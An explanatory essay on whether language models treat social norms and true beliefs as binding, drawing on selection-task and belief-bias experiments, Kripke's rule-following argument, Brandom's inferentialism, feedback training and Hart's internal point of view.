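# Do language models treat social norms and true beliefs as binding when they reason?

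## The question and the human reasoning experiments behind it

People often solve a logical problem more easily when it concerns a familiar social rule, and they tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists have studied both effects for decades, and researchers have recently found similar ones in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Psychologists still disagree about what the human experiments measured, and the meaning of the similarity depends partly on the answer.

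The best-known of these experiments is a puzzle about drinking. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule as "if they are drinking alcohol, then they must be 21 or older". Four cards represent four people, and each card has a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to find out whether anyone is breaking the rule. The correct choices are beer and 16, because the beer drinker might be under 21 and the 16-year-old might be drinking beer. The soda drinker and the 25-year-old can't be breaking the rule, whatever is on the back of their cards.

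Richard Griggs and James Cox, psychologists at the University of Florida, introduced the puzzle in 1982. They asked people to imagine being a police officer on duty, and 75% solved the puzzle, according to the magazine Nautilus.

The puzzle is a variant of the Wason selection task, which the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. In Wason's version, the rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The right choice is D and 7, but most people choose D and 3, or D alone. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the psychological literature that fewer than 10% of people choose correctly. Yet the rules in both puzzles have the form "if p then q", and only a p together with a not-q can break either rule.

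| Part of the rule | Drinking-age card | Letter-and-number card | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | beer | D | yes |
| not-p | soda | F | no |
| q | 25 | 3 | no |
| not-q | 16 | 7 | yes |

Some of the failure on the abstract version may not come from reasoning at all. If the rule becomes "if there is a D on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other", D and 3 are the right cards, and about 60% of people pick the right cards for rules of this form. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, credit this result to Jonathan Evans. Evans explained it as matching bias, in which people pick the cards that the rule names and ignore any "not".

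The drinking rule is deontic, which means it says what people must, must not or may do. Wason's rule about letters and numbers is descriptive, which means it says how things are. Sperber and colleagues stress that this difference changes the task. Wason's rule is a claim that might be false, and a D with a 7 behind it shows that it is false. Participants take the drinking rule to be in force, so a 16-year-old with a beer breaks the rule without refuting it.

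That difference is close to what philosophers call normative weight. A consideration has normative weight for a reasoner who treats it as a standard to meet, and so sees departing from it as a mistake, not just unusual.

### Belief bias and the content effect

People also confuse whether a conclusion is true, or seems true to them, with whether it follows logically. A syllogism is a short argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. This syllogism is valid: everything with wings can fly; penguins have wings; so penguins can fly. Its conclusion is false only because the first premise is false. Lampinen and colleagues give an invalid example: all students read; some people who read also write essays; so some students write essays. The conclusion is no doubt true, but it doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays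 might all be non-students.

Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because it is not. If we replace the essay writers in the second argument with professors, so that it concludes "some students are professors", its form stays the same but far fewer people call it valid. Lampinen and colleagues cite a classic experiment by Evans and others in which participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Participants less often made the opposite error of rejecting a valid argument because its conclusion was hard to believe.

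The usual measure of all this is the content effect, a change in accuracy that comes from what a problem is about while its logical form stays fixed:

content effect = accuracy when content supports the logic − accuracy when content conflicts with it

Content supports the logic when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid argument has an unbelievable one. The content effect is the difference in accuracy between these problems and those where content and logic conflict. Someone who judged by belief alone would get 100% of the first group right and 0% of the second, a content effect of 100 points. A perfect logician would show no content effect, but neither would someone who called every argument valid, so a small effect doesn't prove good reasoning. Selection task experiments usually use an arbitrary rule for comparison instead of content that conflicts with the logic.

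The size of the effect depends a good deal on who takes the test and how. Lampinen and colleagues gave people new versions of the selection task and required them to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right. Realistic rules helped, but participants as a whole did not do significantly better than chance. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, clearly beat chance, and they did so only on the realistic rules.

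### Why people do better with social rules

An early explanation was that people may succeed when they can recall a case of someone breaking the rule. In 1972, Philip Johnson-Laird and two colleagues had British participants check whether sealed letters carried the right stamp; 81% succeeded, compared with 15% of the same people on the card version. The postal rule later did not help American students. It helped older British people who remembered a real regulation of that kind, but not younger ones.

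Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, found this unconvincing. People know plenty about food and drink, but a rule such as "if I eat haddock, then I drink gin" does not help them. A rule about which shop receipts need a manager's initials does help, although few participants can ever have seen anyone break it. Cheng and Holyoak proposed that people carry general schemas, sets of rules that they have drawn from ordinary life for dealing with permissions, obligations, causes and so on. The permission schema has four rules:

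1. If you take the action, you must meet the precondition.
2. If you do not take the action, you need not meet it.
3. If you have met the precondition, you may take the action.
4. If you have not met it, you must not take the action.

People miss the last rule in the abstract task. With that rule, they know to check the 16-year-old without having to derive "if not q, then not p" themselves.

To test the idea, Cheng and Holyoak gave students in Michigan and Hong Kong a postal rule and a rule about cholera on immigration forms, with or without a reason for the rule. With a reason, students in both places did well on both problems. Without one, only the Hong Kong students did comparably well, and only on the postal rule, which Hong Kong had used until a few months earlier. A further experiment used an abstract permission rule: to take "action A" one must first satisfy "precondition P". On the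 first problem they attempted, 61% of students solved this version, against 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. Both rules contained the word "must", and both sets of instructions asked whether the rule was "being followed", so neither the word nor the instruction produces the advantage by itself.

In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) objected that everyone has encountered countless preconditions in daily life, so people could still be relying on memory in the contentless version. She proposed a narrower explanation, arguing that cooperation between people who trade favours could not have evolved unless they could spot those who take a benefit without giving what is required in return. Natural selection should therefore have produced a "look for cheaters" procedure, which picks out anyone who has taken the benefit and anyone who has not met the requirement.

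Her rules came from invented cultures, so familiarity could hardly explain differences in how participants reasoned about them. One rule was that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit that a man earned with the tattoo. In another, the rule only described what men in different places ate. All the stories asked participants to look for violations. In two experiments with 24 Harvard students each, 75% and 71% chose the logically correct cards when the rule was a social contract, compared with 21% and 25% when it was descriptive.

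Cosmides then reversed the contract to read, "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logic now requires checking the men with tattoos and the men who are not eating the root, but someone looking for cheats would still check the men without tattoos and the men who are eating it. In two more experiments, 67% and 75% chose the cheats' cards, and one of the 48 students gave the logical answer. This makes it harder to read success on the drinking problem as good logic, because most of these students were looking for cheats, and in the ordinary version that leads to the same cards as logic does.

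It is less clear that they needed a special faculty for it. The reversed rule looks much like the rule in the permission schema that those who have met the precondition may act. Cheng and Holyoak held that once a situation calls up one rule of the schema, the rest come with it, including the ban on acting without meeting the precondition. Cosmides ran further experiments to separate the two theories and concluded that the results favoured hers.

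Sperber and colleagues thought both sides expected too much of the task. They argued that people interpret the rule as they would any remark, rather than working through it as a piece of logic. People draw out its consequences in the order in which these come to mind, stop when the remark seems relevant enough, and pick the cards that bear on what they have found. They succeed when the case that comes to mind is the forbidden combination, p with not-q, and an under-age drinker is a very easy case to think of. If so, the right wording and context should produce success on any subject. Sperber and colleagues supported that prediction with four experiments that used only descriptive rules. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, later applied the same theory to deontic rules. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*,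 defended the conclusion that psychologists had greatly overrated the task as a tool for studying inference.

Two of these explanations require people to treat the rule as a norm. Cheng and Holyoak's schema consists of "must" and "may", and they contrast regulations, which an authority imposes for some social purpose, with causal rules, which only help people predict what will happen. Cosmides's explanation relies less on the norm. She defines a cheat as someone who fails to pay a cost that he took on by accepting a benefit, which implies an obligation, but people search for cheats by checking costs and benefits. The relevance account doesn't require a norm. Participants take the rule to be in force, but they succeed through ordinary comprehension, which can produce the same success with a rule that obliges nobody.

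Even on Cheng and Holyoak's theory, the person turning the cards doesn't have to accept the rule. She only has to understand that it forbids something, so a 16-year-old who thinks the drinking age is absurd can still solve the puzzle.

*Deontic Reasoning and Wason's Selection Task*, Martín and Valiña's review of work up to 2025, still lists as open questions whether there is a distinct deontic advantage and, if there is, whether it is innate or learned. *Pragmatic Reasoning with a Point of View* (Holyoak and Cheng, 1995) notes that children of nine can solve the full task with deontic content. This doesn't show that the ability is innate, because by that age children have had years of being told what they may do and what they must do first.

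### What a language model learns from text

A language model learns from text and feedback, without a childhood or an evolutionary history of trading favours. In the first stage of training, a program runs the model over a very large collection of text, and at each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average of −log *P*(actual next token | the text so far), which makes the model give more probability to what the writer actually wrote. In a later stage, developers train the model on feedback. People or another model grade its answers, or an automatic check does so when an answer is clearly right or wrong, and further adjustments make highly graded answers more likely.

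Text carries traces of what is right and what is true, although the prediction stage has no separate signal for either. People write about what they do, such as ordering beer. They also scold, apologise, pass laws and report arrests, which leaves a record of what they approve of. They mostly write what they believe, and many everyday beliefs are correct, so a model that has learned that penguins don't fly will predict the next sentence about penguins better than one that hasn't.

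So it is not very surprising that Lampinen and colleagues found human-like content effects in language models, or that Abe and colleagues found models more accurate on deontic rules than on descriptive ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the effects, neither of which requires a model to hold itself to a standard. Models may copy the mistakes that people make in writing, or relying on content may be useful to models, as it is to people, because most situations that either encounters are believable.

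### Predicting, conforming and being bound

A model might treat a norm or a truth in three ways, and a correct answer to the drinking problem is compatible with all three.

A language model might predict the norm. Given a story in which a barman serves a 16-year-old, it gives a high probability to a sentence about the barman losing his licence. Predicting a truth is similar, except that a good predictor must also predict falsehoods. In a children's story about a flying penguin, the next sentence is likely to describe the penguin in the air.

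A language model might merely conform, which means that its output fits the norm or the truth, whatever the reason. For example, a model conforms to the drinking age if it refuses to help a 16-year-old buy beer because its training rewarded such refusals, or if it never mentions alcohol.

Or the model might treat the norm or truth as binding, that is, give it normative weight. A departure then counts as a mistake to correct or answer for, even when going along with it would be the more likely text. The standard for beliefs and assertions is the truth norm, which says that they are correct only if they are true. If a model that treats this norm as binding has told someone that penguins fly, the fact that the claim is false is itself a reason to retract it, whether or not anyone has complained. Philosophers disagree about what else being bound involves and whether a machine could be bound.

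The question is whether language models ever treat norms and truths as binding. The old memory explanation is a useful warning because it closely resembles the suspicion that a model has only learned which texts are likely, though a model has vastly more examples to draw on. Cosmides could test the memory explanation on her students by inventing a culture that none of them had heard of. This test is harder to set up for a model, whose training data may include her paper.

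## Following a rule and matching a pattern

Any number of correct answers will fit more than one rule. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil learning to count in twos. The pupil counts correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. He may have understood the instruction as we would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, and so on", and nothing he wrote before 1,000 rules this out. Showing him the same examples again won't help, because they fit his reading as well as the teacher's. If the teacher adds a second rule for interpreting the first, the pupil may misread that one too.

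Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, gave the best-known version of the argument in 1982. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, and Kripke picked a small one for convenience.) Kripke then defined an odd operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Sum | Answer if "+" means plus | Answer if "+" means quus |
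|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 + 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

The woman now meets 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that she didn't mean quus all along, in which case she should have answered 5. Her past sums can't settle it. She might reply that her method was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 whenever either heap has 57 or more marbles. She might say instead that she was always disposed to answer 125. But she is also disposed to get some long sums wrong, so being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it the one she should give.

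In *Wittgenstein on Rule-Following*, Long summarizes Wittgenstein's point as the claim that nothing in a person's actions or thoughts determines which rule she is following, though he calls this a helpful misdescription. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, shows that conforming to a rule takes very little. Anyone who does something while some condition holds conforms to the rule "do this if that condition holds". For example, a woman who orders a soda on a wet Tuesday conforms to a rule requiring soda on wet Tuesdays.

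Suppose a language model learns to add from all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers below 57 (57 × 57, counting zero). A model that adds and a model that "quadds" would make the same predictions on these sums, so the measure of error used in training would be the same for both. The model's answer to 68 + 57 therefore depends on the network's design and on how training adjusts it. Training on more text would raise the limit above 57 but not remove it, because any collection of text is finite.

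If we run the model and it prints 5, we know what it does, but we need a standard to call that a mistake. Here the standard comes from the people who wanted the model to add. Kripke similarly argued that calculating machines jam and wear out, and that what counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer meant the machine to do.

Kripke's sceptic was talking about people, whose schooling is also finite, so we shouldn't be quick to conclude that people follow rules while models match patterns. Kripke's answer, which he found in Wittgenstein, is that nothing about the woman on her own makes it true that she means plus. Other people count her as meaning plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when she strays. Pettit also appeals to shared human practices, and he explains how creatures that didn't yet follow rules could have come to do so. A critic had suggested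 that his explanation presupposes what it sets out to explain. If some account of this kind is right, we can't tell whether a model follows a rule from its answers alone. We also have to look at its history and at those it interacts with.

### Proudfoot's criteria and the content effect

In *Robots and Rule-following* (2004), Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, concludes that most future "artificially intelligent" machines, and perhaps all of them, will not use language, have concepts or reason. She contrasts Alan Turing, who cared only about a machine's behaviour, with Wittgenstein, who also cared about its history and environment. Her view is externalist, meaning that whether something reasons depends partly on facts outside it.

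In another paper from the same year, Proudfoot set out three conditions that anything must meet to follow a rule. Natarajan, in *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?* (2024), applies them to language models:

- Social environment: it acts among others who treat some behaviour as correct and some as wrong.
- Normative weight: it attaches normative weight to acting in accordance with the rule. Someone who gives 5 as the square root of 25 does so because 5 is correct, and not by a lucky draw.
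- History of prescriptive training: it has learned through examples, reward and punishment.

Natarajan finds a thin social environment in the prompts people write and their reactions to the answers. Prescriptive training also seems easy to find. The loss function, which measures the error that training reduces, acts as a punishment. Human feedback supplies rewards, and prompts often contain examples.

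Natarajan holds that to learn whether models give weight to the rules of reasoning, we must learn whether they give weight to society's norms, practices and beliefs. Models reason best when the content agrees with what society takes to be true, and this content effect suggests at first sight that they do give weight to those norms, practices and beliefs.

So it matters to Natarajan which of Lampinen and colleagues' two suggested origins is right. Natarajan thinks a model that copies from human writing could merely be behaving as if it followed a rule, whereas the usefulness explanation involves normative weight.

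Natarajan uses a thought experiment to try to decide whether a model is following a rule or matching a pattern. "Medieval Chinchilla" is a language model trained on medieval texts. It completes "The Earth is" with "flat", and it shows content effects that fit medieval beliefs. Galileo tells the model that the planets go round the Sun and gives his evidence. Natarajan expects the model to reject this because it learned the old beliefs in training. Galileo then edits the model directly so that it puts the Sun at the centre. Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) found that edited models give the new statement a high probability but don't bring related beliefs into line with it, so Natarajan expects that Medieval Chinchilla would still hold that the Sun goes round the Earth.

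Natarajan concludes that content effects are artefacts of the training data and don't show models giving normative weight to true beliefs. On this account, models meet the other two conditions for reasoning but not this one, so they don't genuinely reason. The thought experiment concerns only astronomy, but the conclusion must also cover social norms, because Natarajan treats norms and beliefs together. The strength of the conclusion is also unclear. Natarajan rejects Proudfoot's view that the obstacles are practical, writing that giving weight to truths "is not possible in principle" for these models, but elsewhere limits the claim to models "as they stand at the moment".

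Natarajan is right that the content effect doesn't establish normative weight, though a shorter argument is enough. A perfect logician would show no content effect, so the effect can't be a sign that a reasoner gives the rules of logic their full weight. Explaining the effect by its usefulness wouldn't establish normative weight either, because a forecaster who always predicts rain in November will often be right without supposing that it ought to rain.

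The further claim that models give truth no weight doesn't follow. Medieval people also learned their astronomy from books and teachers, and Natarajan expects them to answer as the model does. (Educated ones would have said that the Earth is round, and a model trained on their books would probably have given the same answer.) People can hold a false belief and still care about the truth. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre spent centuries checking their tables against the sky because they wanted to predict the planets' positions accurately. The thought experiment is mostly about where a model's beliefs come from, whereas normative weight concerns how a believer responds on learning that a belief is false.

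Galileo's conversation with the model comes closer to testing this, but Natarajan only predicts how it would go. The prediction is doubtful, since information in a prompt often changes a model's answers without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The editing result is evidence that models can be incoherent, but editing changes a model without presenting it with any reason for the change. If a surgeon could implant one sentence in a person's brain, that person's beliefs might become just as incoherent.

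The "in principle" claim depends on the premise that language models can't go beyond their training data. This is plausible for a model trained only to fill gaps in a fixed set of texts. But many current models also search the web, run code and train on problems whose answers are checked automatically, so the results can contradict their training texts. It's still possible that such contradictions have no normative weight for the models, but Natarajan's premise no longer shows this.

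Natarajan may also apply the other two conditions too loosely. A weather program learns by reducing a loss, and people type queries into a search engine and click on the results. If that is enough for prescriptive training and a social environment, language models aren't special in having them. Nobody disapproves of anything when a program compares a predicted word with the actual one, although human feedback is a bit more like correction. The distinction between following a rule and matching a pattern then depends almost entirely on normative weight, which Proudfoot's example doesn't explain, because a pocket calculator also gives 5 as the square root of 25 without relying on luck.

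### Acting because of a rule

In a 1954 paper, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished merely conforming to a rule from obeying it, which means acting a certain way because the rule requires it. This seems to create a problem for anyone learning to talk, who would already need a language to grasp the rules of language. Sellars answered with a case between the two. A honeybee's turns and wiggles make up a dance that guides other bees to nectar. The bee has no idea of the dance as a whole, but its moves fit together because bees that danced this way helped their hives survive.

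A language model's sentences seem to be tied to the rules of language at least as closely as a bee's moves are tied to the dance. Training kept the adjustments that produced fitting sentences, so the pattern those sentences fit helps explain why the model produces the words it does. Sellars thought that children begin in much the same way, guided by adults who know how the sentences should come out. Children go further when they learn to judge and correct what people say, including what they say themselves.

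Sellars's colleague Robert Brandom built a theory of language on this idea. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues against regularism, the view that norms are just regularities in what people do. He objects that it loses the difference between what people do and what they ought to do. If most drivers on a road speed, speeding is the regularity there, but it is still against the law. Kripke's example adds a second problem, because any finite run of behaviour fits many regularities. Whatever someone does next will fit one of them, so nothing she does will count as a mistake.

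Brandom also rejects the opposite view, which he calls regulism, that following a rule always means consulting an explicit statement of it. We would then need another rule for applying the statement correctly, another for applying that one, and so on. So there must be norms in what people do before anyone states them. People treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect, and they can do this without an explicit rule.

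The practice that matters most for language is giving and asking for reasons. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, describes making a claim as committing oneself and taking responsibility for what one has said. Others can always ask whether the speaker was entitled to the claim. In a bar where the drinking age is 21, it might go like this:

1. Assert. The barman says that Tom is old enough to drink. This commits him to Tom's being at least 21, and it's incompatible with Tom's being 16.
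2. Be challenged. A waitress says that Tom is in her son's class at school. The barman's entitlement to his claim is now in doubt.
3. Defend or withdraw. The barman produces Tom's passport, or he takes the claim back. If he does neither, the waitress has good reason not to rely on his word.

The barman and the waitress each keep track of what the other is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. The theory is called inferentialism because it explains a claim's meaning by its role in reasoning: what follows from it, what would support it and what it excludes. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad stresses the last step of the exchange, because speakers are bound by how they repair or withdraw what they have said.

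Whether a model's answers are consistent with each other is easy to check. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) treats each answer as obliging the model to answer related questions consistently. For example, a model that names Paris as the city where something happened shouldn't then name Portugal as the country. This applies only to answers given in the same kind of context, since a sarcastic remark doesn't contradict a sincere one, and a claim in Euclidean geometry doesn't contradict one in hyperbolic geometry. A model that fails such checks is breaking the rules of the practice, but passing them isn't enough to show that the model is bound by those rules, because matching patterns could also make its answers consistent.

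### Whether a language model can make a commitment

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, uses Brandom's theory to argue that current models take no part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. He defends and extends the original article, which argues that models conform to patterns of good inference without grasping that the patterns have authority. When a child says something wrong, other people treat her as having taken on a commitment, and they expect her to answer for it and correct it. A model learns which words tend to follow others, which Sambrotta considers a different kind of norm from the norms of inference. He thinks human feedback adds some correction but doesn't change the kind of norm the model learns.

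Sambrotta concludes that a chatbot doesn't assert anything, even when it offers reasons or takes back a claim. He considers whether it might make assertions on someone else's behalf, as a spokesman does, but replies that it usually doesn't speak for any identifiable person or organisation. He also considers whether it might be an immature speaker, like a small child, but that would require a partial grasp of the norms of inference, and he thinks models have none. He is more sympathetic to the idea that users treat the chatbot's words, in a kind of make-believe, as if a responsible speaker had produced them. He calls the chatbot's utterances "degenerate speech acts", which look like assertions but lack the commitments that assertions require.

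His reply about spokesmen doesn't fit every case, because a company can be held to account for its chatbot's statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information about bereavement fares that a customer got from the chatbot on its website. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this.

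Other writers also focus on the missing accountability. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that keeping score requires people to assess and answer to one another, and describes a structural difference between contributing to communication and taking part in the exchange of reasons. According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), when a text makes a claim more strongly than its evidence allows, readers may reason from the claim as if it were secure, and the speaker will never have to answer for their conclusions. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model's words can refer to real things while its claims about them are false or unstable. Poibeau argues that a factual source needs more than a connection between words and things, and that we should look at assertion, commitment and accountability.

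These arguments are right that current chatbots plainly lack social standing in ordinary life. A chatbot that gives bad advice doesn't lose a friend or a job over it. But Sambrotta wants to show that the model itself can't respond to norms, and its lack of social standing isn't enough to show that. A castaway has nobody to answer to, but she can still notice that she has miscounted the days. Sambrotta also rightly insists that we can't judge someone's normative status by their words alone. But if retracting a claim isn't evidence that a model can be bound by norms, then failing to retract one isn't much evidence that it can't be.

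The question is open even among inferentialists. Brandom separates sapience, the ability to use concepts in reasoning, from sentience, the awareness that animals have. Many philosophers think sapience requires sentience. R. Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience*, published in April 2026 and cited by Sambrotta, takes an inferentialist approach to language models.

### Agreement as the standard of truth

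Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that Brandom's theory, inferentialism, fits language models rather well. People readily infer "this is a fruit" from "this is an apple". A traditional logician would say that they are leaving out a premise, that all apples are fruit. Sellars and Brandom hold that the inference is good without it, because of how people use the two words. Language models also learn such inferences from how people use words, not from programmed rules of logic. Arai and Tsugawa add that text-only models have no senses, so a theory that begins with links between words and things seems to fit them poorly compared with inferentialism, which begins with links between sentences.

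They then propose a consensus theory of truth for chatbots, on which a claim is true if it is correct by the norms of the community that uses the language. These norms reach the model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate reward model, which gives each answer a score, learns from their choices by reducing this quantity:

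loss = −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The reward model's loss is about 0.69 if both answers have the same score, 0.13 if the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it's 2 points behind. Reducing this loss teaches the reward model to score answers as people would. The language model is then trained to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Arai and Tsugawa hold that the feedback determines which sentences the model ought to produce, and that negative feedback is a sanction in Brandom's sense.

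The formula for the loss includes which answer a person chose, but not why. One person may prefer an answer because it's true and another because it's flattering, and both choices have the same effect on the loss. Even if all the raters agree, they may be choosing the answer for some reason other than its truth.

Arai and Tsugawa provide a good test of their own theory. Suppose someone replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout a model's training data. They say the model would probably come to believe it, because its only contact with apples is through people's words. If the raters also preferred the rainbow answer, a simple consensus theory would count it as correct. But any rater could pick up an apple, see that it isn't rainbow-colored, and conclude that the consensus had been wrong all along and should change.

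McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, discusses a similar objection from the philosopher John McDowell, who rejects the idea that the answers people are inclined to give determine the correct way to apply a rule to a new case. If everyone began to answer 5 to 68 + 57, they would all be adding incorrectly.

Defenders of consensus can define it as the agreement people would reach after full and open inquiry. That is closer to truth, but it is very different from a rater's choice between two answers on a screen. Brandom's theory need not equate truth with consensus either, because he distinguishes what people take to be correct from what is correct. Arai and Tsugawa note that he uses this distinction to avoid relativism. Agreement is more plausible as the source of some social norms, such as which side of an escalator to stand on.

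A low rating is also probably not the kind of sanction that creates a commitment. Brandom imagines a community in which people must show a certain leaf before entering a hut. The community might punish someone who enters without one by beating him or by banning him from a festival. A beating can change what he does next time, and a low rating is similar in this respect. A ban takes away a permission he had as a member of the community. Training adjusts the model's weights but doesn't take away a permission, because the model didn't have one.

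Arai and Tsugawa know that Brandom would suspect them of regularism. They reply with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between an outsider, who sees only people's dispositions, and the members of a practice, who follow its norms. The distinction may well reconcile norms with natural science, but it applies to a model only if the model is a member of the practice, which Sambrotta denies. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models really use concepts in reasoning. So inferentialism may be a good account of how a model's words get their meaning without showing that the model is bound by what it says.

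### The functionalist reply

Functionalists explain mental states by what they do, and they can argue that following a rule doesn't require belonging to a practice. On this view, a model follows a rule if it has the right dispositions, or if the rule has the right causal role in producing its answers. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) survey the arguments and evidence for such views. They also warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that predicting words is all a model can do because it was trained to predict words. This doesn't follow, because what training rewards doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. Sambrotta comes close to this fallacy when he infers what kind of norm models can respond to from how they learn.

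Dispositions alone won't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, because people can be disposed to make mistakes. Many functionalists therefore appeal to history. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies-or-bees and is never wrong. But if evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, then its function is to detect flies, and it misfires when it responds to a bee. Training selects among a model's internal states in a comparable way. Millière and Buckner describe an argument that human feedback can give some of these states the function of representing the world, because the feedback favours states that contribute to accurate answers.

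Researchers can test for this kind of error. Millière and Buckner imagine a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. A probe, a simple program that reads information from the model's internal activity, might show that the model had recorded the subject as plural. Researchers could then change only that record to singular. If the model then writes a singular verb, the wrong record probably caused the error.

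The quus problem arises here in a new form because training is finite. A state that helped the model with sums below 57 helped it compute quus as much as plus. A functionalist can reply that we should look at how the model gets its answers. If it carries digits in the same way for numbers of any size, and nothing in it treats 57 as special, then plus is the better description. Researchers have found general mechanisms of this kind. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, a small network learned to trace chains of assignments in computer programs, such as a = 5, b = a, c = b. It first used shortcuts tied to particular content, then learned a procedure that worked for any variables. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that language models have a general circuit for syllogisms, which the models' knowledge of the world can override.

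Some philosophers require more than this for reasoning. Under Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition", someone who draws an inference must take her premises to support her conclusion. Millière and Buckner think the case that language models reason is tenuous on demanding views like this one, and more promising on accounts that require only the right kind of transition between internal states. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the demanding views because they seem to rule out unconscious reasoning and reasoning in animals.

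A function provides a standard by which a state can be wrong. But a thing can fall short of its function without having accepted any standard, as a heart does when it beats irregularly. Functionalists who also want to account for normative weight can look for a mechanism that checks the system's own answers against the rule and corrects those that break it.

The reasoning that some models write out before answering is weak evidence that they are following a rule, even though they sometimes stop and correct a step. Millière and Buckner cite findings that the logical validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right, and that models sometimes perform better after training on steps that make no sense.

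## What makes a social norm or a truth binding

Arai and Tsugawa used Hart's distinction between outsiders and the members of a practice, but for Hart membership wasn't enough. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, points out that members can take two different attitudes to their group's rules. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described one of them in the "bad man", who cares about the law only to avoid punishment. The bad man lives under the law, knows it well and may never break it. But if he thought he could escape punishment, he would consider himself free to disobey, and he wouldn't criticise anyone else for disobeying.

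People take what Hart called the internal point of view when they accept a rule as a standard of conduct. Take the rule that men must bare their heads in church. A man who accepts it takes off his own hat, criticises men who keep theirs on, and thinks it fair when others criticise them too. He uses words such as "ought" and "wrong", and may apply them to himself if he forgets to take off his hat. People don't treat their habits this way, so someone who often says "um" doesn't criticise himself for saying it too rarely.

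Several legal theorists before Hart analysed statements of obligation as predictions. On their view, "You must pay this tax" means roughly that a court will probably punish you if you don't. Hart replied that people use such statements to apply a rule to a case, not to predict punishment. Someone who accepts the tax law thinks she must pay even if she is certain nobody will check.

On Hart's account, people can accept a rule for any reason, including self-interest, respect for tradition or a wish to fit in. Shapiro adds that judges might apply the law just to collect their salaries. People can even accept a rule that they find morally objectionable. So Hart's account gives us no reason to dismiss a language model's disposition to follow a rule and criticise departures from it merely because training produced that disposition. It is harder to know whether the model has the disposition. A model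 may write that it was wrong only because apologies often follow complaints, and the apology may be unrelated to what it does next time.

Critics of Hart have objected that a rule can't become a reason for action just because most people treat it as one. Shapiro agrees, but thinks the objection misses Hart's purpose, which was to make sense of how people think and talk about obligations. Hart's concept of the internal point of view explains what it is to treat a rule as binding, but leaves open whether people should treat it that way.

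### Rules that most people endorse and break

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, pays more attention to when people comply. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she defines a social norm by what people expect of one another. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it there, on two conditions:

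1. Empirical expectations: they believe that enough other people follow it.
2. Normative expectations: they believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, and some also need to believe that those people may punish or reward them.

Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how a norm changes a player's preferences. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation likes mutual cooperation best and mutual defection second best, so she cooperates if she expects the other player to cooperate and defects if she expects the other player to defect.

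So a norm can exist even when hardly anyone follows it. Bicchieri also describes a norm that shaped people's behaviour by leading them to avoid situations where they would have to follow it. The Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer them help they would have to repay. An observer who only counted returned favours would have missed the norm that explained why they worked at night.

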